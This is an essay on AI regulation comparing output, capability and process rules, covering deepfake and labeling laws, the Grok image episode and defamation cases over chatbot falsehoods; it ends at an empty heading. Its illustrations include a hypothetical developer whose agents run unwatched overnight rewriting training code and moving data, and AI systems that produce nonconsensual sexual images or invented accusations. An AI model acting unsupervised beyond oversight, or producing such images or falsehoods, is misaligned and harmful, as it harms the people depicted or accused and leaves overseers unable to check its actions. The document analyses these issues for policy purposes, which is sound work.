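# What AI law should regulate: outputs, capabilities or the development process

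## The three targets and how a law is built around them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) differ in what they regulate. Some regulate what a system produces, as when a state bans sharing computer-generated sexual images of people who didn't consent to them. Some regulate what a system can do, whether or not anyone has asked it to do so yet. Others regulate the company behind the system and how it builds, tests and guards its work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills introduced by US state lawmakers in 2025, and almost 150 enacted. The press calls all of them "AI legislation", although many have little in common.

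An output rule applies to what an AI system produces, such as a text, an image or a recommendation. A capability rule applies to what a model or system can do, which the law may measure directly or through a stand-in. A process rule applies to how a developer builds, tests, secures, documents and supervises its systems.

### The terms these laws use

A modern AI product is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted, example by example, until the model does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. This adjustment is called training. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the company or person that puts it to use, such as a bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on a model it licenses. One company can be both, as Google is. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as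 running code, sending messages or buying things, with little step-by-step direction.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), not operations per second. Lawmakers like it as a proxy for capability because models have tended to become more capable as developers used more compute, and because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) explains. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that governments can also see who is scaling up, since large training runs consume scarce chips and energy. The weakness is that capability is itself a proxy for risk, so a rule based on compute can be a poor match for the danger that prompted it.

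A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, but laws define the term differently. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used two definitions. The first covered large models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical or biological weapons. The second covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The second was easier to apply because it required only arithmetic, rather than testing and judgment about a model's abilities. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation noted in 2026 that this standard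 therefore changes as the field advances.

### Trigger, duty and penalty event

Most statutes don't fit entirely into one of the three kinds, because each part of a statute can have a different target. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, separate a statute's trigger, the fact that brings a company or system under the law, from its substance, the duty that the law then imposes. It also helps to separate a third part, the event that brings a penalty.

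Laws on chemicals and food had this structure long before AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes three such laws. The table lists them alongside SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024.

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Penalty event |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP and, after an amendment, a training cost above $100 million | Submit a safety plan; take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million | Harm on that scale, where a lack of care caused it |
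| US workplace rule on dangerous chemicals (1992) | Use of more than a set amount of a listed chemical | Analyze hazards, write procedures, audit every three years | Failure to carry out those steps |
| US meat and poultry rule (1996) | Processing meat or poultry | Write and carry out a plan to control contamination | A plan that falls short, or a shipment of contaminated food |
| Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals | Use of toxic chemicals in large quantities | Write a plan to use less | Failure to plan, but not failure to follow the plan |

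SB 1047 used a proxy for capability as its trigger, imposed a process duty, and tied its penalty to harm in the world. People who called it a bill about models and people who called it a bill about company conduct were each describing only one of these parts. The three older laws impose similar duties, but the meat processor can be penalized for what leaves its plant, while the Massachusetts factory doesn't have to carry out its plan.

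The trigger also affects what developers choose to find out. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a law applied only to models with some dangerous property, developers would have a reason not to look for it. A law that covers developers because of their compute or spending, and then requires them to test, removes that reason.

### One developer and three facts

Tarn, an invented developer, has a model that runs a public chatbot. The chatbot has falsely told a user that a named accountant went to prison for fraud. The model can also find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them, though no customer has tried this. Inside the company, copies of the model run overnight as agents, rewriting training code and moving data between servers with nobody watching.

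Defamation law, which protects people against false statements that damage their reputation, is an output rule. It applies once the sentence about the accountant has reached a reader, though whether Tarn must pay damages is a separate and hard question. A capability rule would not help the accountant. Any model that can write prose can write a false sentence about a person, so a law against that ability would be a law against language models. A process rule might oblige Tarn to test for invented accusations and to answer complaints, but Tarn could break such a rule without defaming anyone, or defame the accountant despite following it.

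With the hacking ability, by contrast, an output rule doesn't apply until someone asks for attack code and gets it. A capability rule applies once a test reveals the ability or, if the law goes by training compute, once the total passes the threshold. But defenders use the same ability to find and repair flaws, so a restriction on it affects them too. A process rule would require Tarn to run the test, guard the model against theft, and decide in advance which result would stop a release.

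An output rule will usually miss the night work, because the public sees none of what it produces, unless damage spreads beyond the company. A capability rule can cover it, but only if the text extends to models that the developer has not released. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The night work could therefore go uncovered if Tarn used an unreleased successor to the chatbot's model. Even a law that included unreleased models might miss part of the danger by testing only the model. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a developer that uses its own model to trade on financial markets, the danger comes partly from the model and partly from the other systems, strategies and staff around it. A process rule can deal with those directly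 by requiring activity logs, limits on what the agents may access, and a person with the means to stop them.

### When each kind of rule works

Coglianese and Lazer sort regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. Technology-based regulation intervenes while the firm is acting, and prescribes equipment or methods. Performance-based regulation intervenes at the output stage. For example, it may cap workers' exposure to a chemical and let the firm find the cheapest way to comply. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage, and requires the firm to study its own hazards and write its own rules for controlling them.

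Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best type of rule for an industry depends on how cheaply the government can measure outcomes and how alike the firms are. Performance standards are workable where measurement is cheap. Where firms are similar and their technology changes slowly, the government can pick a good method and prescribe it to everyone. Management-based rules are most useful where neither condition holds, because the firm knows far more about its hazards than an agency could learn at reasonable cost. They add that the government still has to find a way to make firms plan seriously and act on their plans.

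Output rules resemble performance standards. Process rules can be management standards, such as a requirement to write a security plan, or technology standards, such as a requirement to store the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, in a particular way. Capability rules fit less well, because an ability is neither a plan nor an outcome. The closest parallel is an aside by Coglianese and Lazer, who observe that a government can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into the furnace instead of measuring them at the chimney. A compute threshold similarly uses an input, training compute, to estimate ability. But training compute has no fixed ratio to ability like the one chemistry sets between fuel and carbon dioxide. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that worked through problems at length before answering. It outperformed many frontier models at coding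 and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

By this reasoning, the gravest risks from frontier models call for management-based rules, because methods change within months and outcomes are hard to measure in advance. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) report in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that scores on tests of general ability often have only a tenuous connection to performance on real tasks. An output rule is workable for a faked photograph, because people can look at the image once it circulates. The older theory therefore gives different answers for different harms, and I don't expect it to yield one target for AI as a whole.

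*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) divides AI rules more coarsely, into "substantive" rules on what developers may do with their systems and "process" rules on how they do it. It argues that limited evidence about a risk can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. It describes the downside of a badly drawn threshold for these duties as some unnecessary paperwork for a few companies.

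That estimate looks too low. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on company practice, warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the documents and review procedures that satisfy a regulator but carries on as before. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none, because it creates an illusion of oversight. Casper and colleagues do offer a partial answer, letting the public and the courts see the documents and compare them across developers.

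### Before the harm or after it

Governments can also rely on liability, leaving a company alone until it hurts someone and then making it pay. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with safety rules that apply in advance and names four considerations: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

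Liability has an advantage when the company knows more about the danger than the regulator does, because the company can fit its precautions to that danger. A regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. But liability deters less if victims cannot trace the harm to its source, or if the harm exceeds the company's assets. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), concludes that using both is generally best, with regulation setting a minimum standard and liability giving the more dangerous firms a reason to exceed it.

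Tarn's accountant knows about the lie, can point to the chatbot it came from, and has suffered a loss Tarn can probably afford to compensate, all of which favors liability. A cyberattack on hospitals or power stations could cost more than Tarn is worth, and investigators might never learn which model helped the attackers. Both problems favor rules set in advance, although Tarn still knows more about its model than any agency does.

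Liability does not fit neatly under any one of the three targets. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a court examines the company's process after harm has occurred. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was.

### Where use-based regulation fits

Much of the debate contrasts rules about models with rules about uses. "Use-based" mostly describes what triggers a law, such as the use of a system in hiring, lending or schooling. The trigger doesn't determine what the law requires. The EU AI Act attaches most of its duties for AI systems to "high-risk" ones, a class that depends largely on intended use, and many of those duties concern process. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A use-based law can also impose an output rule, such as a ban on discriminatory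 hiring recommendations.

Wang and colleagues favor regulating uses and their effects. One model may write children's stories, draft contracts and screen tenants, and each use raises different concerns. A rule for the model as a whole can't account for the details that make each use risky, so it ends up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that some dangers arise in training, before the model has users, and that users are poorly placed to detect a model's tendency to deceive them. They also doubt that use-based laws are less burdensome. HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs or services. On their reading, it could have applied to a small employer that advertised a vacancy on social media. They would prefer a law that applies according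 to features of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research.

Each side has a point about a different risk. A tenant who loses a flat because of a faulty screening tool needs a rule about screening, and the size of the model behind the tool hardly matters. Tarn's night shift, however, has no customer and may not fall under any listed use.

### Acts that no one reads

Agents make the whole scheme harder to apply, because their actions can do harm without any text reaching a reader. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins with a trivial case. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude run a small vending business. When the system moved to the offices of the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The loss built up over a series of prices, orders and gifts rather than coming from a single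 faulty output.

One remedy is to broaden the meaning of "output". The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system already counts "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" among its outputs, which would cover a purchase order or a command to delete a file. But output rules for text could rely on a person to doubt a sentence, check it or decline to act on it before it had any effect. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for agents. Capability rules face a related difficulty because what an agent can do depends on the tools, passwords and other models that its deployer connects to it, which a test of the model alone will not reveal. Process rules can require supervision while the agent works, but agents are useful largely because they need so little of it. When one of Tarn's agents issues a command at three in the morning, it takes effect as soon as a server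 runs it, and the first person to read it may be an engineer investigating a failure afterwards.

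## Bans and labels for deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording made or altered with software to show something that never happened. Laws against deepfakes are nearly pure output rules, since most of them apply regardless of which model made the deepfake or how carefully the developer tested that model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, over half of US states restrict deceptive AI-made media in election campaigns, and nearly all ban sexual deepfakes of people who did not consent. Federal judges have ruled against the election laws of California and Hawaii, while the first person convicted under the federal law on intimate images received a 15-year sentence in September 2026.

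### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* has criminal provisions, which took effect when President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, and rules for online platforms, which took effect a year later.

The criminal part forbids anyone to knowingly publish online an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", which are intimate images made or altered by software that a reasonable person, viewing them as a whole, could not tell from authentic ones. If a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting what the image depicts. They must also prove that the image is not a matter of public concern and that its publication caused, or was intended to cause, psychological, financial, reputational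 or other harm. If a forgery shows a minor, an intent to humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse anyone, is enough. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors.

Nothing in this part forbids making a forgery. Someone who generates a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on a laptop does not violate it, because they have not published the image. The Act also places no duty on the company that built the software.

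The platform rules apply to public websites and apps that mainly host their users' content, and to any that regularly publish intimate images without consent. These platforms must give people a way to request removal. A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a statement of good-faith belief that the person did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties. The FTC (2026) puts the possible penalty at $53,088 per violation.

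The Act gives victims no right to sue people who make or share such images, although the Institute for Law & AI says it does. Victims can receive restitution if a court convicts the publisher, and they can complain to the FTC. The confusion may arise because the Act borrows its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 federal law that does allow lawsuits over real images.

The 15-year sentence went to James Strahler, an Ohio man who had sent women threats and sexual images, some real and some AI-made. He also posted images of boys from his community on a site devoted to child sexual abuse. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. Since the Act's maximum is three years per offense, the cyberstalking and obscenity charges probably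 account for most of his sentence. Still, the federal Act filled a gap, because Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes.

In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that it said published forged nude images of women without their consent (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). The FTC first sent letters to the major platforms before the May deadline, and just afterwards sent warning letters to a dozen companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. In September it was still inviting complaints about platforms that missed the 48-hour limit (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

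The Act's removal duty has drawn more criticism than its criminal provisions. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that the harm is serious but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's text partly supports this worry. A platform risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up, but not if it removes a lawful one in good faith, and the Act sets no penalty for a false request. The exception for matters of public concern appears only in the criminal provisions. A platform with thousands of requests and two days to handle each one therefore has a strong incentive to delete images before checking whether the requests are valid.

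### Strict scrutiny and the election laws

California passed two election-deepfake laws in September 2024, and Christopher Kohls sued over both. Kohls makes political parodies, including a fake campaign advertisement with an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice. The first law, AB 2839, restricted "materially deceptive" images and recordings that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in an election's outcome. Almost anyone who received such material could sue whoever distributed it. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label.

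Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025). He applied strict scrutiny, the demanding test for most laws that restrict speech because of its content, in four steps.

First, the judge found that AB 2839 singled out speech for its content, because it applied only to certain election topics and only to false depictions. It also treated viewpoints differently, since it banned fakes that damaged a candidate but not those that flattered one.

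The court then considered whether the speech belonged to one of the few categories that the First Amendment has traditionally left unprotected. California pointed to defamation and fraud. But defamation law compensates people for actual harm, and AB 2839 required only that harm be likely. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and suffered a loss as a result. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that even a deliberate lie does not lose protection merely because it is false.

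The state then had to show a compelling interest, and Mendez found that it had, accepting that political deepfakes endanger elections. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters had received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote.

California lost at the last step, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means available. It must show that milder measures would fail, not just that they would be less convenient. Mendez listed several: relying on existing defamation and privacy law, banning only falsehoods about when and how to vote, letting only the injured candidate sue, or paying for public education. California's expert testified that fakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert replied that crowd-written notes on social media already work at scale. California had the burden of proving that corrections don't work,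 so Mendez didn't need to find that they do. A state with stronger evidence on that point might do better, though AB 2839 had other defects. When Mendez asked whether the Harris parody was illegal, California's lawyer took no position.

The requirement to label satire also failed. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and in many videos the required text would have filled the screen.

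Hawaii's Act 191 was broader in some respects. From February of each election year until the general election, it made it a crime to distribute deceptive campaign media with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes. One plaintiff wanted to post an AI image of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park accepted the state's interest in honest elections but found, as Mendez had, that Hawaii had not shown existing laws to be insufficient. Act 191 also covered flattering fakes, but Park doubted that this would matter in practice, because no candidate would sue over a fake that won votes. Calvert (2026) notes in *Regulating Political Deepfakes* that the order permanently bars enforcement.

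The California order protects only the named plaintiffs, so it is narrower than headlines about a blocked law suggest. The ruling against the second California law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to act against deceptive election content, rests on a different ground. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) holds that the law conflicts with Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content. The judgment covers the platforms X and Rumble and leaves their free-speech claims undecided. California appealed, and in March 2026 WLF, a free-market legal group, was urging the appeals court to uphold the ruling, according to its *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026). Section 230 does not block the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty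 in the same way, because Congress, unlike a state, can make exceptions to federal statutes.

### Why intimate images differ

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also singles out speech for its content, so a defendant could ask for strict scrutiny. Its criminal provisions are much more likely to survive that scrutiny because they require an identifiable victim and actual or intended harm, and they exempt matters of public concern, which would normally include political satire.

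Labels and other alternatives milder than a ban work less well for sexual deepfakes than for political ones. A political deepfake does harm by making people believe something false, and a correction can undo at least some of that. A label does little for a woman whose classmates are passing around a forged nude of her. Many of them may already know it is fake, and the harm comes from the image being shared, so the direct remedy is to stop it from circulating.

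Precedent only partly supports this. The supreme courts of Vermont and Minnesota have upheld bans on sharing real intimate images under strict scrutiny, but they relied heavily on privacy, and a forgery doesn't reveal anything private about its subject. First Amendment protection can also depend heavily on whether there is a real victim. In an August 2026 ruling, which Cole also reports, a federal appeals panel found that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse material at home as long as it depicts no real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing it.

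Platforms' duty to remove deepfakes is more open to legal challenge than the criminal ban, because the person requesting removal does not have to show harm or intent, and nobody rules on whether the image is unlawful before the platform takes it down.

### Labels and watermarks

Labels seem like a compromise because they leave the picture up and tell people how it was made. California's and Hawaii's election laws made the speaker responsible for labeling, while newer labeling laws place much of the duty on the maker of the generator. The newer laws use visible labels for viewers and hidden marks for software. A hidden mark can be either metadata, which is information attached to the file, or a watermark, which is a faint pattern in the image or sound itself.

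Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generators to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. It also requires those who use a system to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. If the work is evidently satirical or artistic, they can disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil it. This answers much of the objection that defeated California's labeling requirement.

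China's measures on labeling AI-generated content go furthest. Providers of AI generators must add a visible label and metadata, platforms must check uploads for signs of AI generation and label what they find, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. California's AI Transparency Act, which is separate from the two laws in *Kohls*, applies to providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users. These providers must embed a hidden mark in images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free detection tool.

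| Law | Generator's duty | Duty of users or platforms | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Machine-readable mark | Users disclose deepfakes | August 2, 2026; for marking by generators already on the market, December 2, 2026 under a May 2026 deal |
| China's labeling measures | Visible label and metadata | Platforms check uploads and add labels | September 1, 2025 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Hidden mark, optional visible label, detection tool | Large platforms show the origin data they find, from 2027 | August 2, 2026, after a 2025 amendment |

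All three depend on the mark staying in place until someone checks for it. Metadata is often lost, because a screenshot doesn't copy it. Watermarks are harder to remove, and the better ones are designed to survive cropping and compression, but a determined attacker can still defeat them. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that requires neither knowledge of the watermarking method nor access to the detector. It cut the detection rate for the most resistant scheme tested to 43%.

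Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only 38% and visible deepfake labels in just 18%. Even when a generator marks its output, platforms can fail to tell viewers. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video carrying origin data to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial. These findings predate the EU and California deadlines, so they measure voluntary practice. They still suggest that labels will be more useful for identifying honest material than for catching deception, since a person who means to deceive can remove the mark or choose a generator that never adds one.

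A label can give the publisher of a forged nude a legal defense without helping the victim. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing, so a defendant could argue that it does not cover an image with "AI-generated" printed across it.

### Grok and the maker of the generator

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on X discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of strangers, including children, to show them in bikinis or less, and would post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. xAI owned X at the time, so the same company made the image generator and ran the platform.

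Musk responded that the users were responsible. He warned that anyone who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences", as Mike Masnick (2026) recounts on the technology blog Techdirt. Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X. In July 2026 xAI, which was already facing lawsuits over the images, sued one of its users.

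The federal crime was in force throughout, but it was hard to apply to the episode. It covers images that show uncovered intimate parts or sexual acts, and a fake bikini picture usually shows neither. It also punishes whoever "knowingly" publishes such an image. Here the user typed a request and Grok posted the picture, so a prosecutor would have to argue either that the request amounted to publishing or that xAI knew what its software was posting. A defense in the same chapter of federal law protects companies that only provide network access, but it does not extend to creating the content. Both this episode and false statements by chatbots raise the question of whether Section 230 protects a company from claims over what its own model generates.

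The platform duty did not yet apply in January. FOX LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) names X among the companies that received the FTC's letters that May. Even if the duty had applied, it would have done little to reduce the number of pictures. It begins only when a victim finds and reports a picture, and it covers only that picture and identical copies. Grok could produce a slightly different picture in seconds, and the victim would have to find and report that one too.

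xAI, by contrast, could intervene before any picture existed. In mid-January X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. That one change to the generator could prevent more images than any number of removal requests, provided it worked.

Regulators outside the United States mostly targeted the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12, and the European Commission opened one on January 26. Both regulators asked, among other things, whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's features before offering them, which is a question about process even though the images prompted it. California's attorney general acted more directly, ordering xAI to stop creating and distributing the material.

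Legislators have since tried to hold the maker responsible by law. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the ban under the First Amendment. Masnick thinks such apps deserve public contempt, but he calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad" and expects it to fail. A ban on the technology is closer to a capability rule than to an output rule, and it raises the same problem of distinguishing dangerous tools from general ones, because a good image editor that can change a person's coat can usually remove it.

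The EU's May 2026 deal instead prohibits systems built to make intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that reach the market without reasonable safeguards against making such images. Under the second prohibition, a general-purpose image editor stays legal if its maker has taken reasonable steps to prevent this use, so a regulator would have to examine those steps as well as the images.

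## Who answers for false statements by a model

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishing companies in its AI search summaries. The order is an interim injunction that awards no money, so it is narrower than the conclusion some commentators drew, that a company must now answer for whatever its AI writes. The publishers did not have to show that Google had been careless. People who sue for defamation damages in the United States generally do have to show carelessness, which is one reason OpenAI won a case in Georgia a year earlier.

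### Google's own words

Google's AI Overviews are short answers that a model writes and Google displays alongside the usual links. In January 2026, someone searched for the name of the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious practices, associated it with companies that run subscription traps, and advised readers on what to do. The court, LG München I (2026), found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies. The first source listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

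German courts have long treated search engines as indirect contributors to other people's wrongs, so a search company has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice gave two reasons: people need search engines to find their way around the internet, and a search company can't investigate what a page says because it has no contact with the people who wrote it. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because links alone already make the internet usable and Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone.

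The court also reasoned that the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would answer for a falsehood that took investigation to expose. The court therefore treated the summaries as Google's own statements and denied Google the protection that EU law gives to companies hosting other people's content.

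Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. German press law already protects people from false front-page headlines, even if the article inside is accurate. The summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link. Google also pointed out that the text had since changed. But it had not signed a binding promise to prevent the claims from reappearing, and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. Each repetition can now cost Google up to €250,000.

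The court left open whether Google must check a summary before anyone objects to it, because the publishers had already complained by letter, by email and through Google's online form.

Checking every answer in advance would be hard. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) describes an analysis for the New York Times which found that 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. On those figures, a filter that deleted every unsupported answer would remove about 51 true answers in every hundred to catch at most nine false ones. A duty to check after a complaint looks much more workable.

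### A divided line of German cases

Google said it would appeal the Munich order and described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026). No appeal decision has been reported. Because the order is interim, the appeal cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice under German procedure. A case from Hamm, decided under unfair-competition law, could reach that court because the judges allowed an appeal to it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, cites the Hamm case, along with rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Munich, as evidence that German courts are converging on liability.

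The courts have not fully converged. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries. It reasoned that users understand the summaries as digests of other people's websites, and that Google only supplies the technical framework. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, says this approach arguably better reflects the practical realities of AI search. The two rulings can coexist, because a summary could be Google's own assertion about a person without being its own advertising, but the courts' views of what users believe are hard to reconcile.

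In September a court in Aachen agreed with the Munich court. Google's AI Mode, a part of its search service that writes longer answers, had falsely attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor complained the day he learned of it, but Google declined to act, even after a lawyer's warning. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) quotes the court's observation that Google could have checked the doctor's objections with its own AI, which would have identified the statements as false.

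### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

The court gave three independent grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things, had seen repeated warnings, and established within 90 minutes that the story was false. Second, Walters had not proved fault. Third, he had no damages to recover, because he conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the suit too weak to offer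 much guidance for stronger ones.

The first ground could matter most if other courts extend it. Goldman observes that this kind of lawsuit has no future if warnings about errors are enough to defeat liability. But the Georgia court relied on both the warnings and what one well-informed reader knew. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the reasoning to become harder to defend as people come to trust AI answers and stop checking them. A company that advertises its product as a reliable source of answers will also struggle to argue that no reasonable person believes them.

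Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in state court in March 2025 over an AI answer stating that the Minnesota attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told Wolf River they had canceled contracts after finding the claim through Google. If that is right, Wolf River has evidence, which Walters lacked, that readers believed the statement and acted on it. The case has moved slowly, partly because the two sides disagree about which court should hear it. Google moved it to federal court, and Wolf River asked in July 2025 to have it sent back. That request was still pending when the law firm Haynes Boone wrote *Defamation in the AI Age*. There is no confirmed report of a judgment on whether Google is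 liable.

### Fault when nobody wrote the sentence

US defamation law requires fault because the Supreme Court feared that people would stay silent if an honest mistake could ruin them. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that followed, public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They don't have to prove spite. Private individuals generally have to prove only negligence.

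Both tests were designed for publishers with human writers and editors. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's files contained articles that would have exposed errors in the advertisement it printed. The Court held that this did not prove actual malice, because the knowledge had to belong to the staff responsible for publishing the advertisement. No OpenAI employee had read the embezzlement story before Riehl did, so by the same reasoning, accurate information in ChatGPT's training data would not prove that OpenAI knew the story was false.

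Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because its staff knew it would sometimes make things up. The court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error "no matter the care it took", which amounts to strict liability. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he offered none. He also did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading.

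Although defamation law regulates outputs, a negligence case depends on the developer's process. Outsiders can't easily see that process, and Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard against which a court will judge it.

Plaintiffs have a more promising route if they first complain to the company. Eugene Volokh, a free-speech scholar, argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that once a company learns of a specific false statement and lets its model go on making it, a plaintiff can prove knowledge or recklessness in the ordinary way. James Keene's suit against Google in Illinois may test this argument. Keene, whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, says Google told users that he was serving a life sentence, at one point for murdering three women. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends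 Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint describes false statements continuing into that month, long after he says he told the company. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google also failed in July to end a suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. Both rulings let the cases continue without deciding whether Google defamed anyone.

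Notifying a company of a false statement may not prevent similar ones, because a model composes each answer afresh. Google could block the sentence Keene reported and still produce a variation on it, so a court would have to decide how much a company must do to prevent variations after one complaint. A complaint would still be the best first step for the hypothetical accountant whom Tarn's chatbot falsely accused of fraud. It would support an injunction in Germany and help to prove fault in the United States if the chatbot repeated the accusation. It would do much less to win damages for the first false answer, because Tarn's staff knew nothing about it.

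### Section 230 and the company's own words

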